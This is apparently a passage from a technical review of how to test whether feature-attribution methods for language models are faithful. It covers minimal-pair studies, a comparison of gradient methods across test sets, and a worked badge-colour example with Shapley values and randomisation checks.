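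Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used minimal pairs, two versions of a sentence that differ by a small edit. Some edits deleted the only word expressing a sentiment, and others added a clause with a sentiment to a neutral sentence. They scored features in GPT-2 Small rather than words. Features are patterns in the model's internal activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to separate.

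To check that the edits mattered, the researchers measured whether the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction. It did for 77% of deletions and 70% of additions, compared with 50% by chance. The published averages still cover all 100 pairs, including those that moved the wrong way. Keeping only the pairs that moved as expected would be the counterpart of the unchanged-output filter.

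Xie and Al-Moubayed then tested whether the scores could pick out the features that the edit had changed. SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, the latter barely better than chance. They conclude that attribution methods detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. But a deletion removes one word while an addition inserts a whole clause, so adding and deleting the same word would be a fairer comparison.

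They used the average activity over 100 training sentences as the baseline for SHAP, because comparing the edited sentence with the original would make each feature's score proportional to how much the edit changed it. SHAP would then find the changed features automatically.

### When the choice of test changes the winner

Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, investigated whether the type of known answer affects which method a tester would recommend. The comparison involved two gradient methods. One adds up the absolute values of a token's gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding. Serrano tested both on three kinds of sentence:

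- **Published grammar sentences.** The model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and the relevant tokens are those that determine the choice, such as the subject.
- **Grammar sentences written by the models.** These pose the same problem in more natural language.
- **Book sentences.** An example is "The book Great Expectations has Pip as its main character". If the model names the right character, it must have used at least part of the title.

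The table gives the average fraction of tokens a user would have to read, starting with the highest-scored, before reaching a relevant one. Lower values are better.

| Sentences | Model | Gradient size | Gradient × embedding | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grammar | Llama 2 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| | Mistral | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Model-written grammar | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
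| | Mistral | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Books | Llama 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| | Mistral | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Gradient size did best on both sets of grammar sentences, so a tester would recommend it based on those results. On the book sentences, it did worse than the other method, and neither beat a random order. The results for a third model, OLMo, gave no clear reason to use either method on any set.

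Serrano looked for simpler explanations of the grammar results. The published grammar sentences are often nonsensical and were far harder for the models to predict than the other two sets, but replacing them with natural ones did not change the recommendation. The book sentences are longer, but neither the shorter half nor the longer half reproduced the grammar results. Serrano concludes that the known answers in a test should resemble the information the method will have to find in use.

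The results may also have changed partly because the methods had to explain different things. On the grammar sentences, they explained why the model preferred one form of the verb to the other, while on the book sentences they explained the probability of the character's name without comparing it with an alternative. The grammar rules also establish what the correct choice depends on, but the model may have used something else.

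Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. On Mistral-7B, AT2 gave the relevant text a larger share than TokenSHAP did at every prompt length in the main password test. In another experiment, the researchers used each method to choose one word in a neutral prompt, then replaced that word with "negative" to try to make the reply negative. With TokenSHAP's choices, 80% of the replies were negative, compared with 69% for AT2 and 54% without replacement. These prompts were much shorter, so length may explain part of the reversal. Sarpong and Commey report that even evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

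### One prompt with both kinds of plant

Improving a method's results on positive controls can make it worse at ignoring irrelevant text, which a tester who used only positive controls might miss. Wang and colleagues average only the largest fifth of a passage's marginal contributions to find influence that appears only in certain combinations. If an irrelevant passage has 20 contributions that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of all 20 would usually be close to zero, but the average of the four largest would be about 0.13.

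A single prompt can test for both kinds of error:

> Ana's badge is green. Ben's badge is purple. What colour is Ana's badge?

The model's reply must depend on the word "green" but not on "purple". To check this, the tester replaces "green" with "orange" and confirms that the reply changes to "Orange". Replacing "purple" with "orange", or deleting it, should leave the reply unchanged. If the model fails either check, the tester discards the prompt.

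The tester can also calculate exact Shapley values for the two planted words by keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, which takes only four versions of the prompt. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the reply "Green":

| Planted words present | Probability of "Green" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 |
| Only "green" | 0.99 |
| Only "purple" | 0.01 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

The values are

$$\phi_{\text{green}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.99 - 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 - 0.01) = 0.955$$

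$$\phi_{\text{purple}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 - 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 - 0.99) = -0.025$$

The correct score for "purple" is therefore close to zero but not exactly zero. A method that scores every word also has to credit words such as "Ana's", so it will give "green" less than 0.955, and the tester shouldn't expect an exact match. The tester also shouldn't require "green" to score highest, since changing "Ana's" to "Ben's" in the question would also change the reply.

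The tester then asks about Ben's badge instead, which swaps the roles of the two colours without changing the words themselves. To pass, a method has to meet four conditions:

1. The colour that answers the question scores higher than the other colour, whichever person the question is about.
2. The relevant colour scores above the average for all the words in the prompt.
3. The irrelevant colour scores within a margin of zero that the tester chose in advance.
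4. The first three conditions still hold when the sentences about Ana and Ben change places.

The scorer from the beginning of this section, which gives zero to everything the tester planted, fails the first two conditions. A method that gives higher scores to rare words, or to words near the end, scores the same colour higher whichever question the tester asks, so it fails the first condition too. A random scorer ranks the colours correctly for both questions a quarter of the time. Over 20 pairs of questions, it would get nine or more pairs right only about 4% of the time.

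Leave-one-out passes easily, because deleting "green" lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.01 and deleting "purple" hardly changes the probability. The method would probably fail if the tester stated the colour of Ana's badge twice, because it undervalues redundant words.

A language model that rates the words without running the explained model would also pass this test, because the colour that answers the question is obvious from the prompt. To detect such a rater, the tester needs prompts on which the explained model behaves unexpectedly, such as the arithmetic problems in which it ignored "remaining". The rater would probably give that word a high score, but a faithful method would not.

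### Replacing the model's weights

Repeating the injection test on a model with random weights is one form of model-randomisation check. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and compared the importance scores before and after. Some widely used methods highlighted nearly the same parts of the image both times, which suggests that their scores came mostly from the image. Sarpong and Commey list failing such checks as a common problem of attribution methods.

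A tester can apply the check to the badge prompt by scoring its words on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. The untrained copy can't use the question, so "green" should no longer score consistently higher than "purple" when the tester averages over many prompts and both questions.

Passing this check doesn't show that the scores are right. A random scorer would pass, because its scores on the two models are unrelated, which is the ideal result. A method that ranked the trained model's words in the reverse of the correct order could also pass. Both would fail the positive control, because neither would reliably score "green" above "purple".

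Testers can't randomise a closed model's weights because they don't have access to them. As a partial substitute, they can compare two models that give the same reply but depend on different words. If replacing a word changes only one model's reply, a faithful method should score that word higher for that model.
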